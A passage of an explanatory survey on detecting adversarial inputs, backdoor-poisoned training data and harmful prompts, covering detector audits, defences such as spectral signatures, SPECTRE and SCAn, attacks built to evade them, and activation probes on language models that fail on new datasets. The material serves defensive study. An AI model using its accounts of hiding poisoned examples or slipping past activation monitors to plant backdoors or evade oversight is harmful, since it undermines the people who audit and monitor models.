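The converse construction greatly reduces accuracy on normal images, because $f$ rejects every normal image on which $g$ is not robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as 93.6% accurate on normal images and 75.28% accurate under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. A detector built from this classifier for changes up to 16/255 would keep the robust accuracy of about 75%, but its accuracy on normal images would also fall to about 75%. The detector would reject at least 18% of all normal images even though the original classifier labels them correctly.

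The factor of two also appears in certified defences, which provide a mathematical proof of robustness for each image. Tramèr compared a certified classifier that had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 with a separately designed certified detector that had 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. These are only two comparisons, but a stronger attack can't lower the accuracies because they are proven.

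### What a 90% detection rate would imply

Tramèr imagines two announcements about CIFAR-10. One team claims a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Another claims 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a system with a detector, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense. At the time, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so experts would have doubted the first claim at once. By the theorem and its converse, the two claims are equivalent if we ignore computing time, even though the second sounds more modest.

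A classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 would be less surprising now. The leaderboard's best model scores 75.28% at 8/255 and 93.6% on unperturbed inputs, so its accuracy at 4/255 must be between the two. Doubling the distances makes the comparison clearer. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 8/255, about 15 percentage points above the best known.

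Classifiers' accuracy on attacked images may have a ceiling. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained classifiers of many sizes on attacked images and extrapolated that robust accuracy levels off near 90% for perturbations of size 8/255. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images altered to fool the best of these classifiers, because some of the images no longer looked like their original class.

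### Is an impractical classifier a surprise?

The implied classifier is impractical for a deep network because its search for a nearby accepted image is intractable. Tramèr argues that it still matters, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier more robust. Training on attacked images already gives 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 *training* set, which suggests that a lack of data is what limits robustness. Building the classifier from a detector uses no additional data, so a detector strong enough to imply a classifier more robust than any known should surprise us about as much as the classifier itself.

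That argument is weaker than the theorem. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defence which does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed model. The proof uses a specially designed task with many valid answers per question, so it is weak evidence about photographs. The paper also cites a 2022 evaluation of image classifiers by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the defences that did extra computation at test time improved on static ones.

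### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The sum is an upper limit on the robust risk with detection, and may overstate it because an image can be counted more than once.

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks and wrongly flagged at most 20% of normal images, with a classifier that had a 5% error rate. These three rates add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy is at least 56% against changes with a Euclidean size of up to 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy against changes of up to 2. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image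 of a different digit, so an attacker could usually swap in another digit.

The audit gave these results for four detectors whose methods or failures the previous sections describe:

| Detector | Images | Maximum change | Implied robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | At least 43% | 36% |
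| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | At least 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes these implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of them, but one exceeded it by only 2 percentage points. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification.

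The figures are inflated mainly because most of the designers tested only fixed, non-adaptive attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance, though some designers may never have intended them that way. The audit therefore shows that the results are very unlikely to hold against the worst attack, not that the measurements were wrong.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, but an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

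The same comparison is also useful for newer results. *A Few Large Shifts* reports that adding its detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% under the paper's own adaptive attack. It is more informative to compare the 83.08% with the accuracy a classifier can reach at half the perturbation size, which should be well above 55.88%.

### What follows for hidden features

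The proof doesn't depend on how $f$ works. Hidden features are computed from the image, so the theorem covers kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and trained probes at any layer. The distance $\epsilon$ is still measured between images, not between their hidden features.

If the Mahalanobis detector caught every attack up to 8/255 with few false alarms, an ordinary classifier plus a list of class means and a covariance matrix would contain enough information to label images correctly under every attack up to 4/255. Researchers have come close to that only by training networks on enormous numbers of attacked images. Tramèr finds it particularly surprising that a simple statistical test on a network's features could achieve as much.

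However, the theorem doesn't set a maximum detection rate. Better classifiers make better detectors possible, and there is some direct evidence of this. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its detector, unchanged, performed better when the underlying classifier had been trained for robustness. *KoALA* (2025) proves that its detector, which compares two ways of matching an image's features to a class, catches small perturbations if the classes are far enough apart. This guarantee doesn't contradict the theorem, because it applies only when the classes are that far apart.

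### Attackers with fewer options

The theorem assumes that the attacker can reach every image within distance $\epsilon$. With a more restricted attacker, rejection can help much more. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an image's penultimate-layer features any distance, but only along a randomly chosen direction. Against this attacker, every classifier that cannot reject inputs has at least one class on which the attack succeeds almost half the time.

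A classifier that can reject inputs does far better. It accepts an input only if its features lie within $\tau$ of a training example's, and then uses that example's label. An attack along the random line succeeds only if the line passes within $\tau$ of an example from another class. If that example is at distance $D$ and there are $n$ features, the chance is roughly $(\tau/D)^{n-1}$, ignoring constants. For $\tau/D=0.1$, this is one in a hundred with three features and one in a billion with ten. Real attackers can often choose the direction, though. For example, Sabour and colleagues moved an image's features close to those of another image they had chosen.

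Limited computing power can also restrict an attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) attach a digital signature to each input, and their classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Inputs that evade this check exist, so the system fails Tramèr's worst-case definition, but finding one requires forging a signature, which no realistic attacker can do. Ordinary photographs have no such signature, and the paper leaves open whether anything similar could work for image classification.

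Robust accuracy also depends on what the defender is allowed to do. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the defender adapt the model to the unlabelled test images, which may already be altered, and reject some of them. They used Tramèr's converse to design the method, which reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This was higher than the 66.6% they reported as the previous best, but lower than the 79% that classifiers without rejection had reached at 4/255.

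### When rejection has a cost

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object that robust risk with detection counts rejecting any altered image as a success, however small the change. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to take over. One MNIST system had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.82% of normal images. But for 99.3% of test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 2% of its range.

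Chen and colleagues therefore require correct labels for changes up to $\alpha\epsilon$ and allow rejection only beyond that. For two classes, they show that rejecting everything within $\delta\epsilon$ of the classifier's boundary works if the classifier is robust at distance

$$\epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\epsilon\}$$

The best choice is $\delta=(1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\epsilon'=(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. With $\alpha=0$, this is Tramèr's $\epsilon/2$. If the system has to label changes of size up to $\epsilon/2$ correctly ($\alpha=1/2$), the classifier must be robust at $3\epsilon/4$, so the guarantee gains much less from rejection.

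### Inputs with no nearby original

The proof needs a normal original with a known label, and a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The second requirement is a problem for adversarial patches, which replace one small area of an image. If an attacker may alter only one patch, going from $x$ to $\hat{x}$ can change one corner and going from $\hat{x}$ to $x'$ can change another. Then $x'$ differs from $x$ in two places, which is more than the attacker is allowed to change.

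Backdoor triggers can be patches, and the theorem doesn't cover finding poisoned examples in a training set. A harmful prompt may have no harmless original. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit for prompts. They hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. A language model built to solve such puzzles can recover the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The model in the proof is artificial, and the filter has no access to the model's internals. This limit doesn't apply to a probe on the hidden layers, because the probe reads what the model has already computed.

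## Do poisoned training examples separate from clean ones?

In a backdoor attack, the malicious examples are already in the dataset when the defender trains the network. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) took 250 CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks, set one pixel in each to a chosen colour, labelled them "deer" and added them to the 5,000 photographs of deer. The trained network was still 92% accurate on ordinary photographs, but it classified 89% of test images with the altered pixel as deer.

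The defender has the whole dataset but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or whether anyone has tampered with the data. One strategy is to train a network on the suspect data, compute the hidden features of every training example, and examine one class at a time. The network learns to classify most of the "deer" examples by how they look, but the 250 poisoned ones by the trigger pixel. If this difference shows up in the features, the class will split into two groups, and the defender can delete the smaller one and retrain. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) uses the term "latent separability assumption" for the idea that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the features.

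Separation is more plausible for poisoned examples than for adversarial ones, because the network has trained on the poisoned examples and may have learned features specific to the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the second group along the direction in which a class varies most. They process each class as follows:

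1. Compute the mean $\bar\phi$ of the features $\phi(x_i)$ of all examples with that label, and subtract it from each of them.
2. Find the unit vector $v$ along which the centred features have the greatest variance.
3. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\left((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\right)^2$.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

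They then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method works if the poison itself creates the direction of greatest variance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned fraction of the class, $\Delta$ the vector between the means of the two groups, and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

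The last term adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line that joins the two means, and nothing in perpendicular directions. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if neither has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

There is then a threshold such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples exceed it and all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples do.

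Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. If the means are 10 apart, the poison adds $0.05\times0.95\times100=4.75$ to the variance along the line between them. The total of 5.75 is well above the variance of 1 in every other direction, so $v$ points along this line. The clean examples are centred 0.5 from the overall mean and the poisoned ones 9.5 from it on the other side, so their scores hardly overlap. The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because it requires a gap of at least $\sqrt{120}\approx10.95$. But a gap that large is sufficient, not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

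If the means are only 2 apart, the poison adds just $0.05\times0.95\times4=0.19$ to the variance. Real classes vary more in some directions than in others, and if the natural variance among deer exceeded 1.19 in some direction, that direction would determine $v$. The scores would measure natural variation instead of the poison.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap was usually large enough. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned cars to the cat class, the largest singular value of the features, which reflects the spread along $v$, rose by 85%, while the second largest rose by only 16%. In their 16 main tests, each with 250 or 500 poisoned images, the method removed every poisoned image nine times and left 57 out of 250 in the worst case. After retraining, the share of triggered images classified as the target class was always within one percentage point of the share for a network trained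 on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, which increases the natural variation. It did not work on the pixels themselves, where the trigger's signal was too weak.

### Poison in a direction with little variance

Two groups can be close together in absolute terms and still hardly overlap. Suppose the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.2 along the line between them, so the means are ten standard deviations apart. But the total variance along the line is only $0.04+0.19=0.23$, so spectral signatures would use a direction with more variance instead. Dividing by the clean standard deviation solves this by increasing the gap from 2 to 10 and the variance the gap adds from 0.19 to 4.75.

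Hayase and colleagues report that poisoned examples commonly differ from clean ones in such low-variance directions. Their method, SPECTRE, rescales the features so that clean examples have the same variance in every direction, much as Mahalanobis distance does. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and the poison distorts an ordinary estimate of the covariance, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which are designed to give accurate estimates even when a small part of the data is corrupted. Robust estimation needs many examples per dimension, and the features had 4,096 dimensions for only about 5,000 examples, so SPECTRE first compresses them. After rescaling, it scores each example by its distance from the mean, giving more weight to the directions that still have unusually high variance.

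The table shows how often the retrained network classified triggered images as deer in the one-pixel attack:

| Poisoned examples | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned examples, spectral signatures made the attack more successful, because the method removed clean images of deer and left the poisoned examples in the training set. Tran and colleagues had much better results with 250 poisoned examples, so the choice of trigger and classes probably matters too.

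SPECTRE needed its robust covariance estimate to work well. It removed 124 of the 125 poisoned examples with that estimate, 51 when Hayase and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary one, and none when they left out the rescaling.

### Activation clustering and SCAn

A defender can also look for two groups directly, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues do in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They record the last hidden layer's features for every training example and sort them by label. They compress each feature vector to ten numbers, because distances become less informative in high dimensions, and then use k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters. K-means places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps.

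K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller cluster usually contained about 15% of the examples.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. It was generally higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped.
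- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Real deer should come out as deer, and mislabelled trucks as trucks. This was the most reliable test.

Chen and colleagues clustered hidden-layer activations to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, this was 99.97% accurate, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels. It was 100% accurate on traffic signs and on film reviews in which the trigger was a signature at the end. The researchers saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controls only the data.

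Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, used a backdoor that works only on images from a particular class, so the network has to take account of the image's content as well as the trigger. In a two-dimensional view of the features, the poisoned examples mixed with the clean ones. With activation clustering set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the false positive rate was 0% for ordinary backdoors but 77.5% for the new kind.

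Their own method, SCAn, compares classes with each other. It treats the features of an image as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose, and assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. A small set of clean images provides the covariance of this variation. SCAn then fits each class twice, once with a single mean $\mu_c$ and once with two means, and computes

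$$J_c=\sum_i\left[d^2(\phi(x_i),\mu_c)-d^2(\phi(x_i),\mu_{g(i)})\right]$$

where $d^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance and $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the mean of the subgroup to which SCAn assigns example $i$. $J_c$ is therefore the improvement in fit from allowing a second group. Even a clean class fits two means better than one, so SCAn flags a class only if its improvement is far larger than is typical for the other classes. At the same 95% detection rate, it had a false positive rate of 0.15% on GTSRB against the backdoor that defeated activation clustering.

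Tang and colleagues also spent a month searching for a trigger that would evade SCAn. They trained a new network at each of 10,000 steps and made no progress. As with the detectors of adversarial examples, one failed search does not rule out a successful attack.

### Two explanations for the separation

Qi and colleagues discuss two reasons why poisoned and clean examples might have different features. The first, from Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger produces an overwhelming signal. A truck with an altered pixel still has all the features of a truck, so the network can only classify it as a deer if its response to the pixel outweighs its response to those features. Only poisoned examples produce this strong response, which moves their features away from those of real deer.

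The second explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut for the trigger. Recognising deer and recognising the trigger are almost unrelated tasks, and training does not push the network to use the same features for both. The two groups could then differ even if the response to the trigger were not especially strong.

One of Tang and colleagues' experiments fits both explanations. They put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the classes, and the networks assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class. The trigger alone was therefore sufficient.

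Neither explanation implies that poisoned and clean examples must separate. Attackers who control training can train the network to give both kinds of example similar features, and several earlier attacks had done so. It was less clear whether an attacker who can only alter some of the data could do the same.

### Testing whether separation is unavoidable

Qi and colleagues designed two such attacks to weaken both causes of the separation. In the main experiment, they mislabelled 150 images, or 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained a ResNet. They first ran six existing attacks with the same number of mislabelled images. SPECTRE removed 96% to 100% of the poison in every case, so the assumption of separation held for these varied earlier attacks.

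The next table compares each new attack with an ordinary attack that uses the same kind of trigger, either a faint pattern blended into the image or a set of small patches. The figure for each defence is the share of mislabelled images it removed.

| | Blended, ordinary | Blended, new attack | Patches, ordinary | Patches, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a defence | 89% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
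| Spectral signatures | 54% | 13% | 63% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% | 7% | 95% | 0% |

After Qi and colleagues cleaned the data with SPECTRE and retrained the network, the new attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the six existing attacks. They trained networks with and without random changes to the training images and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

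Activation clustering and SCAn also failed against the ordinary blended attack, probably because there were so few poisoned images. Their 0% removal rates against the new version are therefore little evidence that it is harder to detect. When the ordinary attack used 300 mislabelled images instead of 150, activation clustering removed 85% of them and SCAn removed 95%. But the small amount of poison doesn't explain why SPECTRE failed against the new version, because SPECTRE removed 84% of the mislabelled images in the ordinary attack even when there were only 50.

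The results on other datasets were similar but less clear-cut. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger ImageNet photographs, SPECTRE removed 100% of the poison from the ordinary attacks and none from the new ones. On GTSRB, SPECTRE also missed three of the four ordinary attacks completely, while spectral signatures still removed 43% and 74% of the poison from the new attacks. Spectral signatures also removed more than half of the poison on CIFAR-10 when the network was a VGG-16, a different image classifier.

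The new attacks reduced the separation without eliminating it. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to find the best linear boundary between poisoned and clean features, the two groups still had different distributions. This supports the weakest of the four claims about separability, that a classifier trained on both groups can tell them apart. Someone cleaning a dataset needs a stronger claim to hold, because they don't know which examples are poisoned. The attacks also became much easier to detect when they used around 1,000 mislabelled images. They therefore show that an attacker can avoid separation at low poison rates, but not that an attacker can hide any amount of poison.

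Because the attacks weaken both causes together, their success doesn't reveal which explanation is correct.

### Repairing the assumption

Since then, researchers have mostly revised the assumption instead of abandoning it, though some still use it unchanged. Spectral signatures remain a standard tool, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models of computer code. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), on networks that learn one task after another, assumes a minimum distance between the centres of clean and poisoned features and calls this assumption mild. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that it is mild only when attackers don't try to violate it. Separation can also fail in other kinds of model. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied activation clustering to speech models, and the poisoned examples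 in one attack formed no apparent cluster.

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the layers at which poisoned examples separate from clean ones vary with the attack, so a method that reads only the last hidden layer can miss them. Their method collects unusually large or small values from all the hidden layers and uses them to divide the whole dataset into two clusters. It treats the more stable cluster as poisoned, because examples that share a trigger tend to form a compact group. They report that the method works against 22 existing attacks and withstood others designed to evade it.

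*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) responds directly to Qi and colleagues' attacks. At each layer, the method ranks all the reference examples by their distance from an input and records the rank of the nearest one in the input's predicted class. A triggered truck image misclassified as a deer should start far from the deer images and approach them only in later layers, even if it ends up among them. Each class has its own detector for unusual sequences of ranks, which gives more weight to the layers where that class is most distinct. On CIFAR-10, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 94% against the blended attack and 93% against the patch attack, while SCAn detected no triggered inputs.

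However, Mo and colleagues flag triggered inputs when the model is in use, whereas Qi and colleagues designed their attacks to hide poisoned examples in the training set. Mo and colleagues' method also needs 200 clean examples per class. Half of their test inputs were malicious, which makes precision look high. The figures for the blended attack imply a detection rate of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6%. At those rates, if only 1% of inputs carried a trigger, roughly one flag in seven would be correct.

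A more ambitious repair creates the separation deliberately. Qi and colleagues' attacks rely on what a network learns in ordinary training, but the defender controls the training and can change it. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), the defender first trains a reference model strongly biased towards learning the backdoor. Poisoned and clean examples of the target class then form two clusters, and the defender uses the reference model's errors on them to split the data before training a clean model. The most strongly biased model also put most of the target class's clean examples in the suspect set, so the final split uses an earlier, less biased model.

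*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) steers poisoned and clean examples into separate branches of the network during training. The paper tests this defence against an attack designed to make the two kinds of examples have similar features. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 80.8% to 1.9%. But the attack optimises the features of a particular network, and the paper attributes the defence's success to this disguise not carrying over well to a network trained without the attacker's objective. The attack was also easy to notice, because accuracy on clean images was only 75.6% without the defence, compared with 90.0% with it. This is therefore a weaker test than an attack that works through the data alone.

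### Defences that do not look for clusters

Other defences make a different assumption. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to help divide the dataset. The attacker's examples have not shaped CLIP's features, so hiding them in the features of the defender's own network should not be enough to evade this defence. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) first identifies the poisoned classes, then extracts the most important part of the trigger, and finally looks for the examples that contain it.

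Methods that inspect the finished model can also work where clustering fails. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tries to separate a backdoor's features from those that normally identify the target class, and reports that this works very well against Qi and colleagues' blended attack. The method also assumes a kind of separability, but between trigger and class features rather than between two clusters of examples. In the paper's tests, it remained effective against an attack that builds the trigger from the target class's own content.

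Qi and colleagues tried several defences that don't use clustering. One, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small pattern that makes the network assign every image to the same class, then trains the network to ignore it. This reduced the success rate of their patch attack to 2%, but their blended attack still succeeded 72% of the time, probably because its trigger covers the whole image.

These alternatives can also miss attacks. Hou and colleagues point out that many methods for cleaning datasets assume that a trigger is easier to learn than normal features. Some, for example, remove the examples that the network learns fastest. That assumption suits the usual attack, in which every triggered image gets the same label. But an attacker can give each triggered image the label of the next class in the list, or a random wrong label. In Hou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the network learned these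 backdoors more slowly than it learned to classify normal images.

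## Do harmful and harmless prompts separate inside a language model?

A harmful prompt differs from a harmless one in what it asks for, and it need not contain a trigger or be an altered copy of a normal input. A detector that uses hidden features can therefore work only if those features reflect the request itself or something that tends to accompany harmful requests. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on these features, usually separate one known collection of harmful prompts from one known collection of harmless ones almost perfectly. How well they work on other prompts depends on what they have learned, which is much less clear.

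### How to build a probe

A basic probe takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token position. Most language models read from left to right, so the features of the last token can draw on the whole prompt, while those of earlier tokens can't.
2. Run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, without changing it, and record the feature vector $\phi(p)$ of each prompt $p$ at that place.
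3. Fit a linear classifier, which gives each prompt the score $s(p)=w\cdot\phi(p)+b$. Logistic regression chooses the vector $w$ and the number $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-s})$, the estimated probability of harm, is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones.
4. Choose a threshold. The default is a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A company with a live service would instead pick a threshold that flags an acceptable share of its normal traffic.

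Suppose there are only two features, with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$. A prompt with features $(3,1)$ scores $6-1-1=4$, a probability of 98%, so the probe flags it. A prompt with features $(0,1)$ scores $-2$, a probability of 12%, so the probe lets it through.

Any direction $w$ that separates the two collections of prompts will score well in training. If all the harmful prompts are short questions and all the harmless ones are long instructions, a direction that tracks length will separate them as well as one that tracks harm.

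### Near-perfect probes that fail on new datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the features of each prompt's last token from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

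They then tested the probes on three unfamiliar datasets. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so accuracy there is the share that the probe lets through. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy there is the detection rate. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly prompts let through | HarmBench prompts detected | AdvBench prompts detected |
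|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Across all seven models, accuracy was 56 to 99 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar harmful sets than on familiar data, but only 4 to 21 points lower on Dolly. The probes mostly failed by classifying new harmful prompts as harmless. Larger models did not help. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama detected just 16.7% of AdvBench prompts. Results were similar for models not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

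Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes were recognising the style of the training prompts. To check this, they first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same data. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, and usually above 95%, so a classifier can do well on familiar data without any understanding of harm. The probes may not rely on word counts themselves, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The comparison also didn't test whether hidden features carry over to new data better than word counts do, because it covered only familiar datasets.

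In a more direct experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, which turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A support vector machine probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts but only 20.6% of the rewrites, flagging the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to change the form of the sentences as well, the probe correctly classified 96.0% of them as harmless. Logistic regression and a small neural network made much the same errors on the original rewrites.

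The probe was clearly relying on the form of the sentence, but the training data did little to discourage this, because almost all the training prompts with that form were harmful. Since the two datasets were mismatched in this way, the experiment doesn't show what a probe would learn if the harmless training set included prompts like the rewrites.

Alarming words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process.

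The models did far better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe. Three models correctly identified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones in Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use this ability. That is plausible, but the published comparison leaves out the innocent rewrites and the XSTest questions, the harmless prompts on which the probes did worst. Perhaps a model works out whether a request is harmful mainly when someone asks it to. In that case, a probe would have less to detect when the model is given only the prompt.

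### How accuracy can collapse while the ranking survives

A low detection rate on a new dataset does not have to mean that the separation has disappeared. Suppose the new prompts have a different format, which adds the same vector $\delta$ to the features of every prompt, harmful or harmless. The new score is

$$w\cdot(\phi(p)+\delta)+b=s(p)+w\cdot\delta$$

Every score moves by the same amount, so the order of the prompts stays the same. Suppose harmless prompts used to score between $-4$ and $-2$ and harmful ones between 2 and 4, and the new format subtracts 5 from every score. Harmless prompts now score between $-9$ and $-7$, and harmful ones between $-3$ and $-1$. The AUROC is still 1, but with the threshold at 0, the detection rate drops from 100% to 0%. A threshold of $-5$ would restore perfect detection, but the defender would need some data in the new format to find it.

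Wang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so their figures only set limits on how well the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. For example, the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 41.7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 14.0% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. A flagged harmful prompt must score higher than a harmless one that the probe let through, and such pairs make up $0.417\times0.86\approx36\%$ of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. A missed harmful prompt must score lower than a flagged harmless one, which accounts for another $0.583\times0.14\approx8\%$ of pairs. The order within the remaining 56% is unknown, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.36, worse than chance, to 0.92, which would be quite good.

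A high AUROC on new data shows that some threshold would separate most pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but not that a threshold chosen beforehand would be close to it.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

If models recognise harm best when asked about it, a probe might work better on the model's activations after such a question. Tillman and Mossing tried this on GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). They call the method prompted probing and recommend it when a service can spare some extra computation, because it needs less training data and generalises well.

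David and Fomin extended the idea to three open models and held out each of 13 datasets in turn. Nine of these contain malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an application built on the model. The researchers compared the malicious prompts in each held-out dataset with a shared pool of harmless ones. Both work for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

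The table compares an ordinary probe with one that reads the features after an appended instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. The figures are averages over the nine datasets:

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Detection at a 1% false positive rate, no instruction | Detection at a 1% false positive rate, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
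| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |

AUROC rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, and it rose most where the ordinary probe was weakest. On HarmBench, for example, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Llama also had the largest gain in average AUROC, at 3.8 points. Probes that combine information from many tokens usually improved as well.

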